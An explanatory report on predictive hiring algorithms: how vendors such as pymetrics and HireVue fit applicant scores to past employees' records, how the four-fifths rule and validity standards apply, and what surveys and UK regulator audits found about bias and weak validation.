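# Predictive hiring algorithms trained on past hires and performance records: how vendors build them and what biases they inherit

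## What is a predictive hiring model?

A predictive hiring model is a statistical model that scores job applicants using an employer's records of past applicants it hired or rejected, or of employees whose work it has measured. Many employers buy the model from a specialist company, called the vendor. Scoring applicants is an old practice. China examined candidates for its civil service thousands of years ago, and the US government tested soldiers in both World Wars, after which American industry adopted testing too. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) notes that cognitive tests have disadvantaged minority applicants ever since they came into wide use, often despite similar performance on the job. With a predictive model, a psychologist no longer has to decide which answers deserve points, because a computer works that out from the records.

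*Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) divides hiring into four stages, and Raghavan and colleagues used the same division in their survey of eighteen vendors. Sourcing builds a pool of candidates, screening narrows it, interviewing assesses those who remain, and selection determines who gets an offer. The boundaries are loose. For example, a video interview that software scores before a recruiter watches it is part of screening, even if the employer calls it an interview.

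Employers use predictive models mostly to screen applicants, because that is the stage with the most applications to review. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe recruiters sifting thousands of applications for a handful of openings, and cite a study in which recruiters of software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each resume. Algorithms rarely make the final decision to hire, but a rejection at screening still ends the process for that applicant. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied the vendor pymetrics, whose clients received 2,404 applications per position on average. They treated "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, since no hiring manager could read that many applications.

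### Fitting a score to past employees

These models use supervised learning. A computer takes past cases with recorded outcomes, finds the pattern that links the facts of each case to its outcome, and applies that pattern to new cases.

Suppose a company employs twelve salespeople. The vendor records two features of each person: whether they had an earlier sales job, and whether they reacted quickly in a short computer game. The vendor also records a label, the outcome the model is to predict, which here is whether the person's manager rated them a top performer. The twelve salespeople are called incumbents because they already hold the job, and their records are the training data. The table groups incumbents who have the same values for both features.

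| Earlier sales job | Fast in the game | Incumbents | Top performers among them | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| yes | no | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| no | yes | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| no | no | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

The computer then counts each top performer as 1 and everyone else as 0, and picks the weight for each feature that brings the scores closest to these values (in the simplest version, by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps). Here the weights are 0.67 points for an earlier sales job and 0.33 points for speed in the game.

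The vendor then sets a cut-off score for applicants, say 0.5. An applicant who has sold before but plays slowly scores 0.67 and passes. One who has never sold but plays fast scores 0.33 and fails, even though one in three incumbents with the same features was a top performer. Twelve rows of data and a cut-off have created a requirement for sales experience that nobody at the company chose. The calculation also does not test whether the managers rated their staff fairly.

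Real models have many more features and weight them in more complex ways, but the parts are the same. Li and colleagues trained a model on applicants for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. Their label was whether an applicant, once interviewed, received an offer and accepted it. At pymetrics, the features come from twelve or sixteen online games. The vendor compares how at least 50 current employees in the job play with how random people from its database play, so the label is, in effect, whether somebody resembles the staff the client put forward. The score runs from 0 to 1, and in the vendor's standard analysis 0.5 separates "recommend" from "do not recommend".

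All of these labels are proxies for good work. One is a manager's opinion, another is the outcome of a hiring process, and the pymetrics label depends on whom the client chose as examples. As Li and colleagues point out, supervised learning also assumes that what held for past cases will hold for future applicants. This assumption is less safe for some applicants than for others.

### Filters, fixed rules and language models

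Much of the software that rejects applicants involves no learning of this kind. The most common hiring technology is the applicant tracking system, a database that tracks each candidate through the hiring process. Many of these systems let recruiters filter resumes by keyword or requirement. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Fuller, Raman and colleagues of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany, found that most recruiting systems drop applicants who fail a set criterion, such as having no gap in full-time employment, regardless of their other qualifications. Most also use a college degree or an exactly worded skill as a proxy for ability or work ethic.

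Such a filter can do serious harm. In the same study, 88% of employers agreed that their process screened out qualified candidates for high-skill jobs because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description. But people chose those criteria and can read, dispute and delete them. A predictive model derives its criteria from past outcomes, including patterns that nobody at the company noticed or would have defended. Raghavan and colleagues made the same distinction when they assembled their sample, excluding vendors that only applied rules or marked coding exercises right or wrong.

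General-purpose language models differ from predictive hiring models. A recruiter can paste a resume into ChatGPT and ask for a score out of ten, but its developer trained it on an enormous body of general text, and nobody has fitted that score to anyone's later performance in the job. The score may well be prejudiced, but the prejudice comes from the general training rather than the client's own records, so remedies applied to those records will not remove it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a vendor can use a language model to turn interview answers into features and then fit a score to data on a client's current employees, and that fitting makes the model predictive in the sense used here.

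### Validity

A score deserves weight only if it is valid, meaning that it indicates how well a person will do the job. American law takes its standard vocabulary for validity from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted jointly. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. The guidelines allow three kinds of evidence of validity.

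A test has criterion validity if data show that its scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance, as when salespeople with higher scores go on to sell more. It has content validity if it is a fair sample of the work, as when a programmer writes code at the interview. To establish construct validity, the employer shows that the test measures an identifiable characteristic, such as leadership, and that this characteristic matters for success in the job.

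Criterion-related validation is the most natural kind for a predictive model, because its makers have already fitted it to an outcome. Any model will match the data it was fitted to to some degree, as the toy model matches its twelve incumbents, so the informative test uses people whose records played no part in the fitting. The test is also only as good as the criterion. If the criterion is managers' ratings, a good result shows only that the score predicts those ratings.

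Under the guidelines, the evidence an employer needs also depends on how it uses the score. Evidence that supports a pass mark may be too weak to support ranking applicants from best to worst, if ranking has a greater adverse impact than the pass mark does. A pass mark should normally match the proficiency the employer expects of its ordinary workforce.

### Two ways to break the law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant can use it to challenge a hiring procedure on two legal theories.

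Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. For example, a model might use sex as a feature and give men extra points. Disparate impact occurs when a procedure applies the same rule to everyone but passes one group much less often than another. This can be unlawful if the employer lacks sufficient justification, even if the disparity was unintended.

A disparate impact case runs in three steps, on what Raghavan and colleagues call the most common reading of the statute:

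1. The plaintiff shows a significant disparity between groups in selection rates, the share of each group that passes.
2. The employer defends the procedure by showing that it is valid and that the business needs it.
3. The plaintiff can still win by producing an alternative procedure with less adverse impact that the employer could have used at little cost.

Under the guidelines, an employer therefore needs evidence of validity only to defend a procedure that has adverse impact. This gives vendors a stronger reason to keep selection rates similar across groups than to prove that their scores are valid. By contrast, the American Psychological Association's principles for personnel selection direct practitioners to check for predictive bias, where a test systematically over- or under-predicts performance for some group, and expressly reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes.

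The guidelines were still in the federal code in June 2026, but the EEOC is close to withdrawing them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Plaintiffs can still sue under both theories of discrimination, as the law firm Littler noted in August.

### The four-fifths rule, worked through

Adverse impact is a substantial difference in selection rates between groups, whatever its cause. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

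If a model passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, or 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. This is below 0.8, so the model fails the four-fifths rule.

Chance could still have produced the gap, and the usual check is a two-proportion test. Pool everyone first: 102 of 200 people passed, a rate of 0.51. Then divide the gap between the groups by the amount of variation that luck alone would typically cause if both groups really passed at that common rate:

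z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5

By convention, a z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in twenty. Bommasani and colleagues call a result adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. This model meets both conditions.

Either measure can mislead by itself. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass, the ratio is 0.67, which looks worse than the example above, but z is only 0.9 and one or two applicants having a bad day could explain the gap. If 60% of 10,000 men and 58% of 10,000 women pass, z is 2.9, so the difference is almost certainly real, but the ratio is 0.97 and few people would call the gap substantial. The guidelines leave room for judgement. A gap smaller than one-fifth, such as a ratio of 0.81, can still count as adverse impact if it is significant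 in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

The impact ratio also depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose that men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with women's average score somewhat lower, so that 60% of men and 42% of women pass, a ratio of 0.70. If the client lowers the cut-off until 90% of men pass, about 80% of women pass too, and the ratio rises to 0.88. If it raises the cut-off until only 10% of men pass, about 4% of women pass, and the ratio drops to 0.41. Only the cut-off has changed, not the model or the applicants, so a vendor's ratio for one client may not hold for another that hires more selectively.

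### How many employers use them

Nobody has a reliable count of the employers that use predictive hiring models. Bommasani and colleagues repeat the most widely cited figure, that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. An earlier finding by Fuller and colleagues was less specific. Of the employers they surveyed across three countries, 94% used a recruiting system to initially filter or rank candidates for middle-skill jobs, and 92% did so for high-skill jobs. Those systems include filters for degrees and employment gaps, so the survey is little evidence of how many employers use trained models.

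The best recent figure is much lower. It comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, of its research panel. Among respondents, 39% had AI somewhere in their human resources function and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had it in human resources. Even the 27% is too broad here, because the most common recruiting uses include writing job postings and scheduling interviews as well as screening resumes. SHRM did not weight the sample to match American employers, and the report gives its size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

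Other surveys show how much the wording of a question can affect the answer. In a 2026 Resume Genius poll, which CPA Practice Advisor reported in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, nearly 80% of hiring managers used AI in recruitment, but only 6% said that it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another 19% said it screened people out using rules that humans had set. In the vendor HireVue's *2025 Global AI in Hiring* report, 61% of respondents used ChatGPT at work, while 35% used AI to screen resumes. Li and colleagues cite an older survey with a more relevant question, in which the consultancy Mercer found that in 2020, 41% of US firms used algorithms to predict how well a worker would fit. They also warn that accurate adoption rates are "elusive".

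The share of employers that knowingly use a trained screening model is probably well below SHRM's 27%. The share of applicants who are screened by one could be considerably higher, because the heaviest users are large employers. HireVue's algorithms alone served more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies in May 2023, and the pymetrics data cover 3.4 million applicants at just 156 employers over four years. Small firms also use such models, often without buying one, when they advertise on LinkedIn or ZipRecruiter and the platform's own model suggests candidates.

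## What did the survey of eighteen vendors find?

Outsiders can rarely inspect a predictive hiring model, because vendors keep the models and the employee data behind them private. Raghavan and colleagues therefore studied what vendors tell the public, reviewing the websites of eighteen companies that sold algorithmic screening tests in April 2019. They presented the results at a computer science conference on fairness in 2020. Their counts cover what the vendors disclosed and don't measure whether the models worked.

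### How the researchers chose the eighteen

The survey started with the 300 best-funded recruiting companies on Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. Two reports on hiring technology, including Rieke and Bogen's *Help Wanted*, supplied another 22 names, for a total of 322. Thirty-nine had no English-language website. Most of the rest, such as job boards, did not assess candidates at the screening stage, which left 45. Of these, 22 either made no obvious use of prediction or offered no explicit assessment, and 5 published too little to classify, leaving the 18 vendors surveyed.

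For each of the remaining eighteen vendors, the researchers followed every internal link on its website, downloaded the reports and watched the webinars. They did not ask for product demonstrations because they limited the study to public information. They tried to find out what features the test measures, what outcome it predicts, whose data the vendor trains it on, how the vendor validates it, and what the vendor promises about bias.

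Fourteen of the eighteen vendors had 50 employees or fewer, and half were in the United States. Known funding ranged from about $1 million to HireVue's $93 million.

### What vendors disclosed

| Question | Answers among the 18 vendors |
|---|---|
| Features | 11 used questions, 6 analyzed video interviews, 6 used games (some did more than one) |
| Target and training data | 15 offered custom or customizable tests; 8 of these trained on the client's own past and current employees |
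| Validation | 5 published anything at all, and only 1 of them published several studies |
| Fairness | 15 mentioned bias; 7 of these discussed legal compliance or adverse impact; 3 of those named the four-fifths rule |

Vendors that used a client's data generally let the client choose the label, such as performance reviews, sales or how long people stayed. The other seven customizable tests did not need the client's records. Typically, an expert or the client picked the competencies relevant to the job from a fixed list, and the vendor combined an applicant's scores on them into a single "fit" score. One of these companies, 8 and Above, profiled more than 60 traits from a recorded video cover letter. The sample profile in the survey came from a 30-second recording.

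Evidence of validity was the weakest part of the record. Good & Co., the vendor with the best documentation, had published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire, the conventional part of its product, and a detailed comparison of scores across demographic groups. It offered nothing similar for the new part, the algorithm that turned those scores into recommendations based on "culture fit".

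Some of the fifteen vendors that mentioned bias were referring to human recruiters rather than their own tests. The vendors that made concrete claims all defined fairness as similar selection rates across groups. Koru, which measured seven traits such as "grit", reported that its test had shown no bias against women or minorities in any panel since 2015. When a model showed adverse impact, HireVue and pymetrics removed or downweighted features that correlated with a protected attribute. Knockri called its system unbiased because its database contained no benchmark of an ideal candidate. That explanation is incomplete, because any system that scores candidates needs some standard for what makes one better.

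Similar selection rates are a narrow test of fairness. Suppose a model ranks men by ability but scores women at random, and half of each group passes. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though the model can't tell which women are more able. Psychologists call it differential validity when a score predicts job performance better for one group than for another. Raghavan and colleagues argue that American law gives vendors little incentive to look for it.

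### Custom or pre-built?

A vendor can train a custom model on one client's employees, or build a model in advance from many companies' data and sell it to everyone. Raghavan and colleagues describe this choice as a statistical bias-variance trade-off, where "bias" means systematic error, not discrimination. A custom model uses data from the right workplace but on few people, while a pre-built model uses data on many people, most of whom work elsewhere.

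Suppose a vendor wants to estimate how strongly reaction time correlates with sales at one client. If the correlation is weak, an estimate from n employees will typically be off by about 1/√n by chance. That is 0.14 with 50 employees and 0.014 if the vendor pools 5,000 employees from many companies. But if the true correlation at this client differs from the average across those companies by 0.10, the pooled estimate will be off by about 0.10, however many employees from other companies the vendor adds.

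The client with 50 employees is therefore better off with the pooled model, while a client with 400, whose own data would give an error of about 0.05, is better off with a custom one. In this example the two approaches have the same error at around 100 employees. A real model estimates many such relationships at once, so a custom version would usually need more than 100. The vendor also doesn't know in advance that a client differs from the average by 0.10, and measuring the difference takes more data than a small client has.

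Many companies keep poor records of how well people perform. Some employees will not have time to take the test, and those who do may not resemble the applicants the model will later assess. A model of one firm's successful staff also favors applicants who resemble them. Good & Co. used this as a selling point, inviting clients to "[r]eplicate your top performers". Both Good & Co. and Teamscope also measured a candidate's fit with a particular team. Bias is hard to define at that scale, because a team of eight, for example, has too few people in any group to compare.

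Pre-built models avoid the quirks of one employer's data and can learn from a wider range of people. But many of them score general traits such as grit or openness, and these scores are hard to verify. A vendor can check a grit score only against another test of grit, and psychological tests of the same trait do not agree perfectly, so there is no firm benchmark. Koru and Plum.io tried to combine the pre-built and custom approaches by using a fixed set of pre-built trait scores that experts weighted for each client's job. Raghavan and colleagues found no clear best practice. They expected large clients to be better able to use custom models, while small clients would have to assume that the pre-built model came from jobs and applicants similar enough to their own.

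### What the researchers recommended

The survey ends with five recommendations:

1. Vendors should be more open about their practices, because policymakers cannot write good rules or oversee the industry without that information.
2. Vendors should monitor other signs of bias besides disparate impact, including differential validity.
3. Vendors and regulators should recognize the limits of any test that only compares outcomes. A result for recent graduates applying for sales jobs in Michigan may not hold for high school dropouts applying for warehouse jobs in New York. Such tests also require data on protected attributes, which employers often lack, and they do not settle whether a particular feature belongs in the model.
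4. Regulators may need to rethink the legal standard of validity. Machine learning can find correlations that nobody understands, so a model may be statistically valid and still exploit one that is ethically indefensible.
5. Vendors should explore techniques for reducing disparate impact, and the EEOC should clarify how the law applies to them. If software can cheaply find an equally accurate model with less adverse impact, a plaintiff can argue that the employer should have used it.

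Raghavan and colleagues relied on vendors' websites, so they could not detect problems in any particular model, and a vendor might do much more than it advertises. To compare companies on equal terms, they also ignored news articles and conference talks, and they note that practices may have changed since April 2019. They consider the most serious gap to be that they could not find out how well the tests work. The sample came from a list of start-ups ranked by funding, which is likely to miss long-established test publishers. Given these limits, the figure of three vendors that named the four-fifths rule is a minimum for how many tested against it. Eight vendors trained on client data, but the survey does not show how many applicants each one scored.

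### What became of the main vendors

In 2019 HireVue, the best-funded company in the survey, analyzed applicants' facial expressions as part of its video assessments. It dropped that component in March 2020 and announced the decision the following January, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021). HireVue said that advances in language processing had made the analysis of words more predictive. Raghavan and colleagues had raised a different concern, that a face can reveal ethnicity, age or even health, and that it was hard to tell whether a model was using such information.

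HireVue no longer takes the label for its interviews from a client's personnel files. In a summary of its methods, HireVue (2022) explained that it trained its scoring system on more than 125,000 ratings that its own expert interviewers had given to past candidates' answers. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes the same approach, with a separate model for each competency. In a 2026 guide for corporate buyers, HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the models' scores and expert ratings across 99,411 responses. The scores therefore match the raters' opinions of interview answers fairly closely, but this does not show that people who answer well go on to work well. Training on these ratings keeps one employer's past favoritism out of the label but introduces the raters' own preferences.

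HireVue also uses general-purpose language models alongside its scoring models. According to the same guide, Anthropic's Claude summarizes interviews for recruiters, while OpenAI's models help match test content to a job description. OpenAI's models also generate the questions for AI Interviewer, a voice-based product that HireVue (2026) launched in June. HireVue describes adverse impact tests for the models that score candidates, but for the summaries it lists other safeguards, such as keeping the text close to the transcript. A lukewarm summary could still end an application, just as a low score could. AI Interviewer can also grade spoken English on fluency and pronunciation, which the company's standard interview scoring ignores, and pronunciation may well be a proxy for national origin.

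HireVue's public claims have become more specific since 2019, when it advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment". It now names the statistical tests a scoring model must pass before release and cites three outside audits, one of which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue now discloses more than most vendors did in 2019, but this is the company's own account, and readers have to request the audit summaries.

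Two other companies from the survey, OutMatch and Harver, have merged. OutMatch, a hiring software firm in Dallas, announced in HR Tech Feed's *OutMatch Acquires Amsterdam-based Harver* that it had bought Harver to add high-volume hiring to its tests and video interviews. PrivSource's *Harver Acquires pymetrics* (2022) dates OutMatch's purchase of Harver to May 2021. The merged business kept the Harver name and completed its purchase of pymetrics in August 2022. In the announcement, Harver (2022) called pymetrics "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". Harver's website had no statement about bias when Raghavan and colleagues read it in 2019, but by 2025 Harver was promising employers that they could hire in a "fundamentally less biased way". Passing the four-fifths rule cannot justify the word "unbiased", as the example of the model that picks women at random shows.

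### What British inspectors saw

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had access to internal documents and staff that Raghavan and colleagues lacked. Between August 2023 and May 2024, its auditors read design documents and interviewed technical staff at companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools and had volunteered to take part. The resulting report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), also covers tools that search for potential candidates, and it excludes generative AI and biometric analysis such as emotion detection. Its findings therefore do not simply update the 2019 counts.

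Most of the providers trained a single model on data from all their clients and supplied the same model to each one. Only some gave each client a separate version. This suggests that pooled models are more common than one might expect from the survey's eight custom vendors, though the two samples differ too much to establish a trend. In Britain, a provider that uses clients' data to develop its own central model also becomes responsible for that use under data protection law, and many providers could not show that it was compatible with their original purpose for collecting the data.

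The auditors found more testing than the websites had shown in 2019. Providers usually checked accuracy before launch, and most checked again afterwards, but they set their own standards. Some kept only data points that correlated almost perfectly with the expected results, while others accepted slight correlations. One had made no formal assessment before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". That tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could correct, but the ICO warned that this standard would usually be inadequate for a system that made decisions by itself.

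Providers usually tested for bias by comparing selection rates, and many used the four-fifths rule as the minimum, even though it is an American rule of thumb. Several providers guessed candidates' sex or ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. The ICO concluded that these guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model passes 60% of one ethnic group and 42% of another, equally large group, an impact ratio of 0.70. The vendor guesses each applicant's group from their name, and one in five people in each guessed group really belongs to the other. The pass rates it measures are then

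0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 42% = 56.4%

0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 60% = 45.6%

and the ratio comes out at 0.81. The model now satisfies the four-fifths rule, though it treats applicants exactly as before. Random errors in the guesses mix the groups together and make any gap look smaller.

One company that searched a large database of profiles had not done its own bias testing. An outside firm had tested for bias, but only with artificial data. The company also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity and let recruiters use the guesses to filter people in or out of their lists. The ICO considered this unlikely to be fair.

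The auditors made 296 recommendations across all the companies, which accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The ICO then followed up with companies where significant risks remained and confirmed that they had begun work on the changes. The ICO regulates data protection, so its audits offer little evidence on whether high scorers do better work.

The ICO next examined the employers that use these tools. More than 30 volunteered evidence for its report *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. Many did not realize this, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). HireVue tells buyers in its guide that the employer "always makes the final call", but it also leaves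 each employer to set its own pass mark. If an employer rejects everyone below that mark without reviewing them, the score alone determines those rejections.

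## How does a vendor turn a client's employees into a score?

The fullest public account of a custom build is probably the one about pymetrics. In the summer of 2020 the company paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to check whether its software enforced the four-fifths rule, and gave them source code, internal manuals and the complete data from one client's project. They found that the software did enforce the rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 conference paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the build, and four of its eight authors worked at pymetrics. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, is longer and has no company co-authors, but they removed the section on model training at pymetrics' request, so the public description of that step is one the company agreed to.

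### The pymetrics build, step by step

To build a model, a pymetrics job analyst first asks the client what the role involves, how senior it is and how the client measures performance in it. Those measures vary between clients and between roles. The client then provides its performance records, and pymetrics staff reduce them to a single label. These steps define what a good employee is, and pymetrics normally revisits that definition only if it cannot produce an acceptable model.

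The incumbents then play twelve short games in a browser or on a phone. pymetrics adapted the games from published psychology experiments. They have no winners or losers, and are used to measure how a person plays. A game about risk might log how often a player gambles and whether that changes after a loss. Bommasani and colleagues list processing speed, trust, altruism and planning among the other traits that pymetrics tries to capture. The games produced 64 features in the code that the auditors examined.

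A data scientist at pymetrics next assembles three groups of players.

| Group | Who is in it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In group | Typically 50 to 100 high-performing incumbents at the client | Training, as the examples to match |
| Out group | Players from the vendor's database, sampled to resemble likely applicants | Training, as the comparison |
| Bias group | Typically more than 10,000 database players who stated their sex and race, in equal proportions from each group | Testing pass rates |

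The database held game data from more than 2 million people at the time. According to pymetrics, over 75% of players answer its optional survey on sex and race. The model does not receive either attribute during training.

The data scientist uses software to clean the raw game data. People play some games differently on a phone than in a browser, and the software can adjust for that. It also drops anyone who missed more than two games, pulls extreme values back to the edge of an accepted range, and fills each remaining gap with the median, the middle value among players. Finally, it rescales every feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.

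Suppose the average reaction time is 400 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 80. A player who takes 320 milliseconds gets a value of −1. A player who skipped that game is assigned the median time. If the median is 392, their value is −0.1, and the model treats them as almost average. Missing values were more common in some racial groups than in others, but the auditors found that the method of filling them in barely changed the impact ratios.

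With the data ready, pymetrics fits a support vector machine. Picture a chart with one dot per player, reaction time on one axis and appetite for risk on the other. The incumbents' dots lie mostly on one side and the strangers' dots on the other. Many straight lines could separate two such clouds, and a support vector machine picks the line with the widest empty strip around it. An applicant's score depends on which side of the line their own dot falls, and how far away. With 64 features the chart has 64 axes and the line becomes a flat surface, but the calculation has the same form:

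score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + b

The x's are the applicant's rescaled features, the w's are weights and b is a constant. If the model used only two features, weighted 0.8 and 0.4, and b were −0.2, an applicant with values of 1.0 and −0.5 would score 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 and fall on the incumbents' side.

Real clouds overlap, so the computer has to tolerate some mistakes. It looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

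½ (w₁² + … + w₆₄²) + C × (sum over all players of max(0, 1 − y × score))

Here y is +1 for an incumbent and −1 for a stranger. The first part favors small weights, which make the strip wide. The second part adds a penalty for every player who falls inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line, and the penalty grows with the player's distance from the correct edge of the strip. C controls how much the strip can narrow to classify more players correctly. This is the textbook version, and pymetrics uses a proprietary one. Wilson and colleagues considered the method reasonable for a small set of features and few labeled examples.

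The model also has to satisfy the four-fifths rule, so the software searches through different sets of features for one that predicts well and passes the groups in the bias group at similar rates. If no set does both, the analyst goes back to the client, and they may redefine the role, choose different incumbents or find a better measure of performance. A failed bias test can thus change who counts as a good employee. If these changes don't help, pymetrics abandons the model.

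Before release, the data scientist fills in a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist reviews the work. Applicants then play the same games. In the usual setup, those at or above the 70th percentile of scores are "Highly Recommended", those between the 50th and 70th are "Recommended", and the rest are "Not Recommended". Clients can change these thresholds. The model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at both standard thresholds.

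Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results and reuses them for any other position the person applies for within 330 days. It also sometimes uses the same model to screen applicants for more than one company. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 such models, so a rejected applicant could be screened by the same model again at a different employer.

### Good employees and strangers

The model learns to distinguish the client's chosen employees from people outside the company, rather than good employees from bad ones, because neither training group includes the client's weak performers. The invented averages below, for two rescaled features, show how much this can matter.

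| Feature | Top performers | Weak performers | Database players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |

Speed doesn't predict who does well at this company, since its best and worst employees are equally fast. Persistence is a better predictor. But the training data leaves out the weak performers, so the model only compares incumbents with people outside the company. Those two groups differ by 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on persistence, so the model gives speed most of the weight.

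A whole workforce might be fast for several ordinary reasons. The company may have always recruited from universities that select quick test-takers, or its staff may be younger than the average player in the database. Current employees may also play differently because their jobs don't depend on the result, whereas many people in the database were applying for work when they played.

The design does have a defense. A screening model has to sort strangers, so it makes some sense to train it on strangers. Let g be how common a style of play is among people who would do the job well, b how common it is among people who would not, and p the share of the database who would do it well. If the in group is a fair sample of everyone who would do well, that style is

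g / (p × g + (1 − p) × b)

times as common among the incumbents as in the database. This ratio rises whenever g/b rises. An ideal model would then rank applicants in the right order without ever having seen a bad employee, and it would not matter that some of the strangers would have been excellent at the job.

The model depends on a fair sample of employees. The in group consists of people the client hired, kept and rated highly, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that choosing them is the main way the client influences the model. If the client has mostly hired one kind of person, the in group's game results will reflect how that kind of person plays.

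### Fifty people, 64 features

A sample of 50 is also small. Chance alone will typically shift the average of a rescaled feature by about 0.14, as it does the correlations in a custom model. Even if the 50 incumbents did not truly differ from a large out group, and the 64 features were independent of each other, about three features would still show a statistically significant gap. The largest of these chance gaps would typically be about 0.36, nearly twice the real gap in persistence in the example above.

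Fitting all the features at once adds to the problem. If the out group also had 50 people, a flat surface in 64 dimensions could separate the two groups perfectly more than 99 times in 100, even if someone had assigned the 100 players to the groups at random. A perfect match to the training data would therefore not be evidence that the model works. Preferring small weights and ending the search with fewer features both reduce this overfitting, but neither adds any information about the job.

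The right remedy is to test the model on incumbents whose data were not used to build it, but again there are too few of them. If the vendor holds back 10 of the 50 and the model identifies 7, its true identification rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. To see how much this matters, a client could ask the vendor to refit the model several times, leaving out a different five incumbents each time, and count how many applicants change tier.

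The bias group is large enough to avoid this problem. With 10,000 players split evenly among five racial groups, pymetrics can measure each group's pass rate to within about two percentage points. It can therefore show quite precisely that a model passes two groups equally often, even though most of the model's information about the job comes from 50 people. The auditors did not examine whether the games predict job performance. pymetrics showed them confidential validation results, and they urged the company to publish them.

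### HireVue: from sales figures to interview ratings

HireVue's early models used a different comparison, which Harwell (2019) described in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (reprinted in the Press Herald). The client's current workers, from the highest achievers to the lowest, took the video interview themselves. HireVue then compared their answers with their past performance, such as how well they had met sales quotas or how quickly they had resolved customers' calls.

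A model trained on employees' performance measures can learn what separates good employees from poor ones at the same company, but it also inherits any flaws in those measures. For example, a call-center agent rated highly for short calls may not have helped the customers. In an early statement about bias, HireVue stressed that its scores predicted job performance, not hiring managers' opinions.

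The features were more controversial than the labels. A half-hour interview could yield up to 500,000 data points from the candidate's words, voice and face, and HireVue's chief psychologist told Harwell that facial movements could make up 29% of a score. The early statement called expressions "a very small percentage" of the characteristics the model reviewed. Both can be true, because a small share of the features can determine a larger share of the score. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue. EPIC's *Consumer Cases* says that 10% to 30% of a score came from the face, and attributes the figure to HireVue.

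HireVue dropped facial analysis in early 2020 after concluding that facial data added very little. Its chief data scientist told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

The same data scientist told Maurer that what people say and what their faces do often align closely, which explains how something could account for 29% of a score and add so little. If candidates who use enthusiastic words nearly always smile too, a model can split the weight between words and smiles. Smiling then accounts for a good part of the score, but removing it would hardly make the model worse, because the words carry the same information. Removing it could still change the score a great deal for an applicant whose face does not match their words,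 perhaps because of a disability.

HireVue (2021) presented the decision as a proactive step based on internal research, while Kahn wrote that it was partly a response to criticism. HireVue's chief executive partly supported both accounts when he said the small gain in accuracy was not worth the public's concern. The announcement referred to "all of its new assessments", so it is unclear how long older models kept the feature. According to Maurer, tone of voice and pauses were still small factors in early 2021. HireVue's *Our science* now lists tone of voice and facial expressions among the things the company does not analyze.

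The label also changed, to expert ratings of interview answers, although *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, October 2021) still described the model's target as a "performance or competency" metric. HireVue trained about 60 raters to score recorded answers on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", using a written guide that described each level. Two or three raters scored each answer. According to HireVue's *The science behind AI scored*, they worked alone first and then compared notes to reach a consensus.

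A new candidate's answer goes through three stages:

1. Software from another company, Rev.ai, turns the speech into text. In HireVue's tests it got 7% to 10% of words wrong for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15% to 30% for rival services.
2. A language model turns the text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. HireVue adapted this model from RoBERTa, an openly available one, and tuned a separate version for each of 19 competencies.
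3. A regression, which is a weighted sum like the one in the pymetrics model, turns the 768 numbers into a score. HireVue fits the weights to match the raters, with added penalties for fitting the training data too closely and for differences between demographic groups.

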